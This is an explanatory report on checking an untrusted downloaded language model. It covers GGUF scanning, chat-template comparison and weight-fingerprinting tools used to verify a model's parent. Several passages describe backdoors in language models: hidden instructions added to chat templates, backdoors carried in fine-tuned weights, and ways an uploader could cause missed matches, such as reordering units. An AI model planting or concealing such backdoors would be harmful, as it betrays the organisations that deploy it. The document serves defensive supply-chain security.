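The team can start by listing everything in the download and scanning it on an isolated machine. It should reject pickle files and scripts unless it has a specific reason to accept them. For a GGUF file, a tool can calculate where the last tensor ends and compare that position with the file's length. Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, does this and also checks the template. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool, which had been public for only two days, and recommended reading its code before using it.

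If a model needs custom code, the team should reject it by default. The team can make an exception for an important model with an unusual architecture, but someone then has to read the Python files and pin the exact version they read. The employee's file shouldn't need an exception, because standard software already supports Llama 3.1.

The team can then extract the chat template from the file and compare it line by line with the one in Meta's official release. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues tested adds fewer than ten lines, which are easy to overlook in a template of several hundred lines but stand out in a comparison. Organisations often customise templates for innocent reasons, so a company that flagged every change would get too many false alarms, but reviewing one template for one employee is manageable. If the team stores the hashes of templates it has approved, it will often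 recognise the next one, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face.

A hidden instruction in the template is a reason to reject the whole file. It shows that somebody who handled the model was malicious, and that person could have altered the weights too.

Even if the comparison finds nothing alarming, rebuilding the package is safest. The team copies the weights into a new file and takes the template, settings and vocabulary from Meta's release. This removes anything an attacker put in those parts or after the last tensor, even if no scanner would have recognised it. Gguf-radar can also produce a cleaned file with the weights unchanged. The result has a new hash, which the team should record before distributing the file internally.

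Some fine-tunes add words to the vocabulary or rely on a changed template, and these may work badly when rebuilt with the parent's vocabulary and template. Rebuilding also leaves the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them. Malware hidden in the weights' digits would survive too, but it would do nothing unless another program extracted and ran it.

The team needs to know which official release to use for both the comparison and the rebuild. So far it has only the uploader's word that the parent is Llama 3.1 8B.

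## Comparing two sets of weights

The security team can check the uploader's claim by comparing the weights in the employee's file with those in Meta's release. If the file descends from Llama 3.1 8B, most of its weights should still be close to Meta's. If somebody trained the model from scratch, the two sets should have almost nothing in common.

### Why weights keep traces of their parent

Two developers who train models from scratch start with different random weights, and two long lists of independent random numbers are almost completely uncorrelated. Training changes both sets of weights a great deal but doesn't make them similar, partly because a network's internal units have no natural order. One model may detect French text with the 12th unit in a layer and another with the 3,000th, so even models that have learned the same thing store it in different places.

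Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, because the parent model already has most of the capabilities the new task requires. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps the parent's arrangement of units.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, applied this idea to large language models. They treated all of a model's weights as one long vector and found that, once pretraining (the long first stage of training) had settled, the vector's direction barely changed during later training, including further pretraining and training on human feedback. They also tried to change the direction deliberately by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA with a penalty for keeping its old direction. The model's performance fell quickly as the direction changed.

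HuRef was meant to protect the copyright of companies that keep their weights secret. A company would convert measurements of its weights into a picture of a dog and publish the picture, and similar dogs would indicate a shared base model. When Zeng and colleagues tested the pictures on 72 people, the participants answered correctly 94.74% of the time. A security team that has both sets of weights can compare the measurements directly, without the pictures.

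The trace also shows up outside HuRef's own tests. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models, using several measures of similarity, and identified every pair that wasn't independent. Their tests still worked after one model had been fine-tuned for a long time.

### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors of weights:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

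Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose a tiny parent model has four weights, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.79, −0.48, 0.33, 0.08). Multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results gives 0.632 + 0.240 + 0.099 + 0.008 = 0.979. Dividing this sum by the product of the two lengths, 0.995 and 0.985, gives a cosine of about 0.999. For an unrelated model with the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3), the sum would be 0.16 − 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.01, and the cosine would be about 0.01.

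With only four weights, unrelated models would often score much higher or lower by luck. The method works on large models because the typical chance score for n random weights is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four weights but only 0.00024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

The cosine also shows roughly how far a child's weights have moved from its parent's. If the parent's weights are W and the child's are W + D, where D is unrelated to W and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). A difference 10% as long as the parent's weights gives a cosine of 0.995. The cosine falls to 0.71 only when the difference is as long as the parent's weights.

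In practice, separately trained models can score somewhat above chance. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports scores of 0.089 between Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Training seems to give networks of similar design some structure in common. Thakur and Khoury found one such pattern by multiplying together the matrices at the start and end of each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token (piece of text) separately. After they subtracted this pattern, seven independently trained models with Llama 2's dimensions scored below 0.001 against Llama 2, while its descendant Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995.

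Direct cosine similarity stays high after most of the changes people make to models on Hugging Face. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with several of its descendants. Vicuna, a popular fine-tune, scored 0.999, as did a merged model. A version that had half its weights pruned and was then trained further scored 0.906. Llemma, which was further trained extensively on mathematics, scored only 0.505.

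The measure fails when matching positions no longer exist. Sheared-Llama 1.3B scored zero even though its developers made it by cutting Llama 2 down to smaller matrices. Reordering a model's internal units also lowers the score sharply, without changing what the model does.

### Standard deviations by layer

Other measures summarise each layer first, so they can compare models whose individual weights don't line up. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used the standard deviation, which measures how widely a matrix's weights are spread. They worked with the four matrices in each layer's attention block, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. For each kind of matrix they listed the standard deviation layer by layer:

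S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L), where σ_l is the standard deviation of the weights in layer l

They rescaled each list to mean zero and variance one, then computed the correlation between the lists from two models. If the models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter list to the length of the longer one.

The curves were nearly identical for Llama 3.1 70B and a fine-tune by NVIDIA. They also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Yoon and colleagues warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion weights.

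In July 2025 the method started an international dispute. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and reported an average correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's, but Huawei denied it.

Later measurements make 0.927 look much less remarkable. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the method to 27 pairs of models from different developers with no shared base. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and five scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at 0.956. The curves of well-trained models apparently often rise and fall in similar places, and curves with only 32 points can easily match by chance. A high correlation on this measure is therefore weak evidence of descent by itself, but it is a reason to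 compare the weights directly.

### Normalization vectors and token embeddings

The normalization layers between a model's large matrices keep the size of its internal signals under control. Each one contains a learned vector with one number per dimension. Llama 3.1 8B has 65 of these vectors, with about 266,000 numbers in total, so a tool can read them all.

Cisco uses these vectors in its Model Provenance Kit because they stay stable during fine-tuning. They are especially convenient for GGUF files, since quantization tools normally leave them at full precision. Yoon and colleagues avoided them because they are easy to manipulate. Someone can set every number in a vector to 1 and multiply the old values into the next matrix without changing the model's outputs. Unrelated models can also appear to match, because most of the numbers are positive and the vectors therefore point in broadly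 the same direction. A high cosine means little unless the team knows what unrelated models usually score.

Another of Cisco's measures uses the embedding table, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector. Training may place the vector for "Monday" anywhere, but its position relative to the vectors for "Tuesday" and "bicycle" depends on what the model has learned. If the rows of E are the vectors for a chosen set of tokens, each scaled to length 1, then S = EEᵀ holds the cosine between every pair of vectors. The tool computes S for both models and compares the results. Rotating or reordering the dimensions of the embeddings leaves S unchanged.

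According to Cisco, the pattern in S is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning. It can't be entirely unique, because any model trained on English will put "Monday" closer to "Tuesday" than to "bicycle". Comparing the patterns also requires the two models to have tokens in common. The kit as a whole misclassified four of 111 test pairs, and all four involved extreme changes such as a completely rebuilt vocabulary.

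### Singular values

A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. Its singular values are these stretch factors, and the list of them from largest to smallest is its spectrum. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the spectrum.

Wang and colleagues, citing earlier research, explain that fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values, while the large ones carry much of what the model learned in pretraining. Their method, GhostSpec, multiplies pairs of attention matrices and compares the largest singular values of the products. It succeeded in several cases where direct cosine similarity had failed or weakened. Llemma scored 0.953 against Llama 2, and Sheared-Llama 1.3B scored 0.889.

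However, unrelated matrices can also have similar spectra. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model not derived from Llama 2, scored 0.503 against it. Wang and colleagues also examined Pangu, which scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B. But in the same comparison, Llama 2 13B scored 0.78 against Qwen1.5-14B, which comes from a different developer. Wang and colleagues describe the Pangu result as a potential link that needs further evidence, which seems right.

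Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, compressed each spectrum further, to a single exponent, α, which describes how quickly large values become rare. In the upper part of the spectrum, the frequency of a squared singular value λ is roughly proportional to λ^(−α). For a model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each, the fingerprint (a compact set of measurements for comparing models) has only 224 numbers. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a derivative with extensive further training, had nearly identical spectra, with α around 2.85, while Llama 2's spectrum was clearly different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines the shape of the spectrum.

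Chen and colleagues used a different summary, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

In this formula each σ is a singular value. Their measure, called Trace, lists t for each layer and correlates the lists from two models, much as Yoon and colleagues did with standard deviations. It gave these results for three kinds of pair:

| Relationship | Range of Trace scores |
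|---|---|
| Independent origins | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Different sizes in the same series | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same base model | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Trace separated models with a shared base from all the others. It was less successful at telling whether two models came from the same series or were independent. A randomly chosen pair from the same series would score higher than a randomly chosen independent pair about 85% of the time.

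The improvement over standard deviations may have little to do with singular values. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights, so if the weights average about zero, t is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix's size. Much of the improvement may instead come from the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, which Trace includes but Yoon and colleagues left out of their main method.

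A moderate score, like those in the middle row, may show a security team who trained a model, but it is poor evidence that a backdoor in one model could have reached the other. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.57 because Alibaba trained them in similar ways, and similar training can make spectra alike even if no weights passed between the models.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a derivative had changed. For each matrix, they found the 256 directions in which the parent's output was largest and did the same for the child. They calculated the angles between the two sets and averaged the cosines of the three largest angles. The score was 0.976 after they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after they used 52,000. Trace stayed at 0.998 or above in both cases.

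This finer measure would be hard to use on the employee's laptop file. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.823 against the base model, but quantizing the base model to 4 bits was enough on its own to lower the score to 0.357. Rounding the weights disturbed these directions more than Alibaba's additional training did, so a low score on a 4-bit file is weak evidence about any training the uploader did.

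All these measures trace a model's weights, not its behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 but started with the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its Trace score against the Qwen model was 0.999. Thakur and Khoury distilled small students that started with random weights. These students scored about 0.002 against their teachers on the centred measure, about the same as unrelated models.

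### How modelDNA makes a comparison

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA combines four of these approaches: standard-deviation curves, normalization vectors, direct cosine and singular values. A 7-billion-weight model takes up about 15 gigabytes, but modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of it. The scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. It can run on a model hosted on Hugging Face, so the team can check the model before anyone downloads it.

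For a safetensors model, the procedure is as follows:

1. The tool reads the file's header to locate each matrix.
2. It translates the names into standard roles, such as the query matrix in layer 7, because developers don't all use the same names.
3. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each matrix and downloads only those parts of the file, along with the normalization vectors.
4. It computes the four kinds of measurement and saves them as a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes.
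5. It compares the fingerprint with those of known models.

The tool calculates random-looking sampling positions from a fixed starting number and the matrix's role, layer and size, so it takes weights from the same places in any two models with the same dimensions. If it chose new positions for each model, it would compare unrelated weights, and even a perfect copy would score near zero. It takes 524,288 weights from a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or one in 32, which is enough for a close estimate of the full cosine.

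A quantized GGUF file stores weights in small blocks, each with a few low-precision integers and the scaling information needed to turn them back into approximate weights. The tool downloads the blocks that cover its sampling positions and converts them back before comparing. For Llama-type models, the software that creates GGUF files also rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices, so the tool has to restore their original order for the two models' weights to line up.

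Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B. The tool read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. The copy's cosine similarity was 0.998 with the original Mistral and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Quantization hardly weakened the match, which is encouraging for the employee's case.

To reach a verdict, the tool averages each kind of measurement and combines the four averages, s₁ to s₄, into a probability:

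p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants b and w₁ to w₄ on artificial models whose ancestry they knew. None of the w values can be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability.

If the tool can't compute a measurement, it fills in the average value for unrelated models. This pulls the result towards "unrelated", although Bin Adil and Aamir present it as neutral. The bias suits their priority of avoiding false accusations, but a team looking for descendants of a known-bad model should check which measurements were missing before it relies on a low score.

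The tool then assigns one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EXACT_COPY | The weights are the same as a known model's |
| QUANTIZED_COPY | The weights look like a known model's at a different precision |
| FINE_TUNE | Someone has changed a known model's weights slightly |
| SAME_LINEAGE | The model descends from a known one but has changed more |
| LIKELY_MERGE | It strongly matches models from two different families |
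| SAME_FAMILY_UNRESOLVED | The evidence is suggestive, or related parents fit equally well |
| NO_MATCH | It matches nothing in the collection |
| INSUFFICIENT | The tool doesn't have enough data to decide |

The tool gives a positive verdict only when the probability is at least 0.90. It reports an unresolved family match when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90. The merge verdict will miss many merges, because a merged model's parents usually belong to one family. For example, the tool returned SAME_FAMILY_UNRESOLVED for AlphaMonarch-7B because its ancestors are all Mistral fine-tunes. A separate function can estimate a merge's proportions if the user names the likely parents.

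### LineageBench and the tool's mistakes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on LineageBench, a collection of 15 real models from six families. They took each model's true parent from its developer's documentation rather than from Hugging Face's parent labels, which the tool is meant to check. They scored 13 of the models against eight possible parents, and the tool ranked the correct parent first every time.

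The test also included 107 pairs that should not match, each consisting of either a model and a wrong parent from another family or two base models from different families. The highest probability among these pairs was 0.66, below the 0.90 threshold. The lowest for a true parent and child was 0.94, for Google's Gemma 2B and its instruction-tuned version.

These results are good, but the collection is small, and perfect scores on small collections are common in this field. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports a perfect score for another method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. LineageBench also leaves out pairs that match a model with the wrong parent from the right family, such as a later version of the same base model. Bin Adil and Aamir reason that these pairs share ancestry, so a match wouldn't be an error. That is fair for a test of ancestry, but a team that has approved only one version needs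 to know which version it has.

The two remaining models tested known limits. SOLAR-10.7B's developers built its 48 layers by duplicating layers of a 32-layer model. The tool returned NO_MATCH and reported the difference in layer count. Bin Adil and Aamir call this honest, but a busy analyst could easily read "no match" as "independent". The other model was a 4-bit copy in GPTQ, a format whose packed weights the tool can't unpack. The tool gave no verdict, although the right parent still ranked first on the measurements it could make. It also can't unpack AWQ, a similar format, or read models that exist only as PyTorch .bin files.

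One of the 13 successes had the right parent but the wrong label. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, but the tool labelled it a quantized copy. Its cosine similarity with Llama 2 was 0.9998, above the tool's 0.999 cutoff for copies, and its developers had saved it in a different number format from Meta's. The error hardly matters in a licence dispute, but it matters a great deal for security, because "quantized copy" suggests that the model has had no further training, and even a light fine-tune can add a backdoor.

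With 4-bit files, the tool is likely to make the opposite mistake and label a plain quantized copy as a fine-tune, with a note that it may be only a copy. The two are hard to separate because rounding to 4 bits can change the weights more than fine-tuning does. By the cosine formula, the 4-bit Mistral's score of 0.998 corresponds to rounding errors about 6% as large as the original weights, while the Nous-Hermes fine-tune moved Llama 2's weights by only about 2%. A model with both changes would score about 0.9978, compared with 0.9980 for quantization alone.

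The employee's file should have both changes, so a score near 0.998 against Llama 3.1 8B would support the uploader's claim about its parent. The score would not show whether the fine-tuning was for business writing or something else, or whether the model was fine-tuned at all. To check for any fine-tuning, the team could quantize Meta's release with the same tool and settings and compare the stored integers. A plain copy should match throughout, while even a light fine-tune would change many of the integers by pushing weights over a rounding boundary.

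## Searching known models and judging a match

Comparing the employee's file with Llama 3.1 8B tests one claim about the file's parent. If they don't match, or if an uploader names no parent, the team has to compare the file with a reference set, the stored fingerprints of models it already knows, and judge whether the best match is close enough to be evidence that the models are related.

### Building a reference set

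Fingerprints are small, so a team can keep many of them. Bin Adil and Aamir supply modelDNA with a reference set that covers 37 base models in 57 megabytes and contains no complete weights. They had planned to cover 41, but the other four exist only as PyTorch .bin files. They included models such as OpenLLaMA to show how high an unrelated model can score when it shares Llama's design.

Every fingerprint in the set must come from the same procedure. If modelDNA's developers changed the rule that picks its sampling positions, new fingerprints could not be compared with the stored ones. The team should therefore record the modelDNA version with each fingerprint.

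Each entry should be a specific release, because a family name can cover unrelated weights. Chang and colleagues sorted 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models by their documented origins. Twenty-seven started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama weights and ten from NVIDIA's own. A team that approved "Nemotron" after examining one of them would also approve models built from different weights. Banning a family is also too broad, since one backdoored Llama derivative is no reason to block every other model derived from Llama. A useful entry gives the exact release and commit, the file hashes, the fingerprint, and the team's reasons for accepting or rejecting the model.

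Even then, a search may not distinguish between two close releases. A fine-tune of Mistral 7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 about equally well, and modelDNA reports a tie if the two probabilities are within 0.03 of each other. If the team has approved only version 0.3, a tie isn't enough evidence to treat the file as a descendant of that version.

Known-bad entries are harder to use. If an attacker adds a backdoor to Llama by fine-tuning it lightly, the result is still almost identical to Llama, so nearly every harmless Llama fine-tune will match it too. The team can avoid this by subtracting Llama's weights from both the known-bad model and the model being checked, then comparing the differences. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same subtraction to estimate the proportions of each model in a merge. They note that differences from separate training runs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine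 close to zero.

For example, suppose the attacker's change has a norm 2% that of Llama's weights. Someone else then fine-tunes the backdoored model, adding 2%, and 4-bit rounding adds 6%. If the three changes are unrelated, the total difference from Llama is √(2² + 2² + 6²) = 6.6%. Its cosine similarity with the attacker's change is 2/6.6, or about 0.30, while a harmless Llama fine-tune would score about zero. A score of 0.30 is far above chance when the comparison covers hundreds of thousands of weights. It still doesn't prove that the model descends from the backdoored one, because two fine-tunes trained on overlapping data can also have similar differences from Llama.

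A team searching for malicious parents will probably have to supply the known-bad entries itself. Bin Adil and Aamir and Cisco both describe collections of ordinary base models, and neither mentions any malicious ones. The team could add backdoored models from published research or from its own incidents. The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face would be poor candidates, since those attacks used templates and hidden bytes. If the weights in those files came from an ordinary model, their fingerprints would match every honest copy of it. Hashes of the files and templates would work better for detecting them.

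### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's kit came with fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 45 families, with 135 million to over 70 billion weights each. By August 2026 the catalogue had grown to 184 models, according to Chang and colleagues. The fingerprints are on Hugging Face, with one file for each checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Cisco warns there that a model with a new or rare architecture may match nothing until the company updates the catalogue.

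The kit makes five measurements of a model's weights:

| Measurement | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | The pattern of cosines among the vectors for a chosen set of tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | How long the token vectors are, as a histogram |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The normalization vectors, joined end to end |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, as a curve from first layer to last |
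| Weight-value cosine | Corresponding layers of the two models |

Cisco describes the last measurement in its announcement as a direct comparison of sampled weights, which should give almost zero for unrelated models, but in the kit's README as a comparison of a statistical summary of each layer. Unrelated models could score much higher on summaries, so a moderate value doesn't necessarily indicate shared ancestry.

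The kit combines the five results into a weighted average called the identity score, which runs from 0 to 1. The measurements that best separated related from unrelated pairs in Cisco's tests get the most weight. The kit leaves out any measurement it can't compute and increases the weight of the others. A high score can therefore rest on only one or two measurements, so the team should look at the full breakdown.

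The README calls a score above 0.75 a high-confidence match, a score above 0.65 a weak match, and anything lower no match. But a search lists up to three models that score at least 0.50, so an analyst may see "matches" that the README's scale counts as no match. The search can also miss a parent model because of its size. The search sorts models into four size groups and compares a file only with models in the same group or the next one up or down. If someone cut a 70-billion-weight model down to 7 billion, the original would be two groups away and would not appear in the results.

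Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, using a cutoff of 0.70, and the kit made four errors. Some involved distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, and the others involved rebuilding the vocabulary before further training. The models in these pairs are related, so all four errors appear to be missed matches. That would be 7% of the related pairs, with no false matches among the unrelated ones. The kit recognised all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, the group the employee's file would belong to.

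These figures may overstate how well the kit performs. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to decide how much each measurement should count. A tool usually does better on the examples its developers used to tune it than on new ones.

### When the configuration decides the score

The kit first compares the two models' configuration files, which describe their architectures. According to the README for version 1.0.0, if the architectures are identical, or if the family and dimensions match, the kit takes the final score from this comparison alone, without using the weights, and reports a "Confirmed Match". The result depends on the identity score only when the configurations are less alike.

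This rule, known as the metadata gate, contradicts Cisco's own definition of provenance, under which a shared architecture doesn't establish a link. Anyone can train a new model with Llama's configuration, and an attacker can copy the file in seconds. In its announcement, Cisco acknowledges that a configuration file "cannot tell whether the weights were copied from another model", but also classifies two models as related if their specifications are identical.

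The gate is hard to reconcile with Cisco's report that the kit correctly identified OpenLLaMA as unrelated to Llama 2, despite their shared architecture. The two configuration files may differ in a detail the gate checks, in which case the kit would have gone on to compare the weights. Or Cisco may have scored the benchmark with the identity score alone. Neither the README nor the announcement specifies which. In either case, the result doesn't show that the kit can reject an unrelated model whose configuration passes the gate.

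Version 1.1.0 still had a form of the gate. Chang and colleagues, who used that version in August 2026, call its normal search score "metadata-gated" and ranked models by the identity score instead. The security team should do the same, and should ignore a "Confirmed Match" that comes only from the configuration. The team also has to download the weight fingerprints separately, because without them a search relies entirely on the configuration and the tokenizer.

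The gate is more likely to create a false match than to hide a real one. If an attacker edits the configuration to avoid the gate, the kit just compares the weights.

Chang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well the identity score works in a search. For each Nemotron model in Cisco's catalogue, they found the 15 models with the most similar weights, its neighbours. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, but 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen, 11.9% of the neighbours of NVIDIA's own models, and none of the neighbours of those built on Llama. The score therefore reflects ancestry on average, but it doesn't necessarily identify the parent. About four in five neighbours of the Qwen-based models weren't Qwen models, though some of those may have been other Nemotron models with the same parent.

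Architecture can still be useful evidence if the team doesn't mistake it for ancestry. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025), from HiddenLayer, presents a tool that recognises a model's architecture from its computational graph. The tool groups consecutive operations into blocks, then looks for signatures, which are arrangements of blocks typical of a known design. An expert writes the signatures after studying a picture of the graph. Schulz and Evans tested the tool on 1,483 models from 104 families, 101 of which had signatures, and it identified 96.4% of the models correctly.

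Schulz and Evans use "family" differently, to mean models whose designs build on one another, so they call RoBERTa a derivative of BERT because it uses BERT's architecture. Two models with the same design and separately trained weights would get the same label. The tool could help a team notice that a supposed text model contains an image recogniser, or that its architecture isn't the one the uploader named. It can't establish whether the weights came from an approved release, or examine the employee's GGUF file, because that file has no stored graph.

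### A test with an exact false-match rate

A team can't interpret a similarity score such as 0.75 without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University designed a test that determines this for each pair of models without a collection of unrelated models for comparison.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the evidence may lead the team to reject. Here it is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are if training started from separate random weights. The test then works as follows:

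1. Choose a measure of similarity and compute it for models A and B.
2. Make a copy of A with its internal units in a random order, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The copy produces the same outputs as A, but its weights are in different positions.
3. Compute the similarity between the copy and B.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are T copies.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as A did, and call that number k. The p-value is (1 + k) / (T + 1), with any ties broken at random.

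Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies for one version of the test. If A scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01.

The p-value is exact because A's units start with random weights and no position is special. If the same weights had come up in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order, so training was as likely to produce any reordered copy as A itself. If B is independent of A, nothing about B favours A's actual order, so A's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places and comes first exactly 1% of the time. But if B started from A's weights, B's units are still in A's order, and A will score higher than the copies.

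This argument holds whatever data either developer used, but it assumes that the random starting weights have no preferred order, that the training method treats all units alike, and that the two models have the same architecture. The usual training methods treat all units alike, but one that gave each unit a different learning rate based on its position would not.

The assumptions about training need to hold for only one of the two models. The team can use Meta's release as A and the untrusted file as B, so strange training by an unknown uploader can't make an independent model match more often. The uploader can still cause a missed match by reordering the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a separate test for that, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

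Making thousands of copies is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit in a feed-forward block of one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in the same order in both models. If the models are independent, every ordering is equally likely, and a standard formula for rank correlation gives the p-value. The test combines the results from all layers.

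The tests compared 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture and found all 69 related pairs among them. The other 141 pairs were independent. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the faster version gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could store. Comparisons of Llama 2 with four independent models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.60. Llemma was among the descendants the test found, although its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2. Its direct cosine similarity with Llama 2 is only about 0.5, which is still far higher than chance can produce.

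Comparing the models' outputs didn't work. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, than to its descendant CodeLlama.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether very similar training could produce a false match. They trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens. The faster test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, which is no evidence of a link. Commercial models train on far more than 18 billion tokens, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on the length of training. The metadata gate in Cisco's README would apparently classify these two models as a confirmed match, because their architectures are identical.

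This test should work on the employee's file if it really is a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes their values but doesn't reorder the units, so the team can still compare the file with Meta's release.

A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would produce a result at least this strong 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance the models are independent. A low p-value also doesn't show whether one model is the other's parent, child or sibling.

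### The Pangu dispute

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows what can happen when a similarity score has no agreed error rate. Yoon and colleagues, publishing as HonestAGI, made their accusation on 4 July 2025. They reported a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over four kinds of attention matrix, with individual values from 0.867 to 0.973. They also found that the two models' feed-forward layers were similar.

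The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said that the architecture had key innovations and that it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei acknowledged following common open-source practices and said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. The original analysis was deleted from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

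Huawei's explanation of the copyright notice is plausible. Developers often reuse open-source code to run a model they trained themselves, and shared code isn't evidence of shared weights. The correlation is more relevant, but its importance depends on the background distribution, the scores unrelated models get on the same measure.

Five of the 27 unrelated pairs that Chen, Shang and Liu tested scored higher than Pangu's 0.927, so by that comparison an unrelated pair would beat it nearly one time in five. The score does look exceptional against the earlier comparisons by Yoon and colleagues, in which even models within the Qwen family ranged only from 0.4 to 0.9.

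Neither background settles the case. Twelve models are too few to show how often unusual scores occur, and the pairs in a background should resemble the disputed pair in size and design. Huawei's denial doesn't settle it either, and The Decoder's account of the denial mentions no competing measurements. The exact Stanford test doesn't apply because the two models have different architectures.

In light of the dispute, Bin Adil and Aamir have their tool print the background scores from its own reference set beside every result, so that readers can see whether a score is unusual.

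### How many errors to expect

A background also has to be large enough to measure rare errors. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but this doesn't establish a false-match rate of zero. If the true rate is f and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − f)¹⁰⁷. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

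f = 1 − 0.05^(1/107) ≈ 0.028

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.8%, or one false match in 36 comparisons. The same calculation gives 3.3% for the 90 unrelated pairs that Zeng tested without an error, and 5.2% for Cisco's 56, assuming there were no false matches among them. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

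Even these limits are somewhat optimistic. Bin Adil and Aamir made their 107 pairs from far fewer models, so one unusual model could affect several pairs. They acknowledge that their perfect result means only that they saw no errors at this scale.

Searching a large reference set multiplies the risk. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, and the team makes 150 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is:

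1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

If the comparisons were independent, an unrelated model would have a 78% chance of matching something in a collection the size of Cisco's original one. They aren't independent, because a model that resembles one Qwen release will probably resemble several others. This makes false matches more likely to come in groups, but the average is still 1.5 false matches per search.

To keep the risk for the whole search at 1%, the team can divide 1% by 150 and require a p-value below about 0.00007 for each comparison. The version of the Stanford test with 99 copies can't produce a value that low, because that would take at least 14,999 copies. For real relatives, the faster version produces p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude below that threshold.

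This problem is smaller when the uploader names a parent model, because the team can test that model before searching the rest. For the employee's file, a single comparison with Llama 3.1 8B at a 1% false-match rate has a 1% risk of wrongly confirming the uploader's claim.

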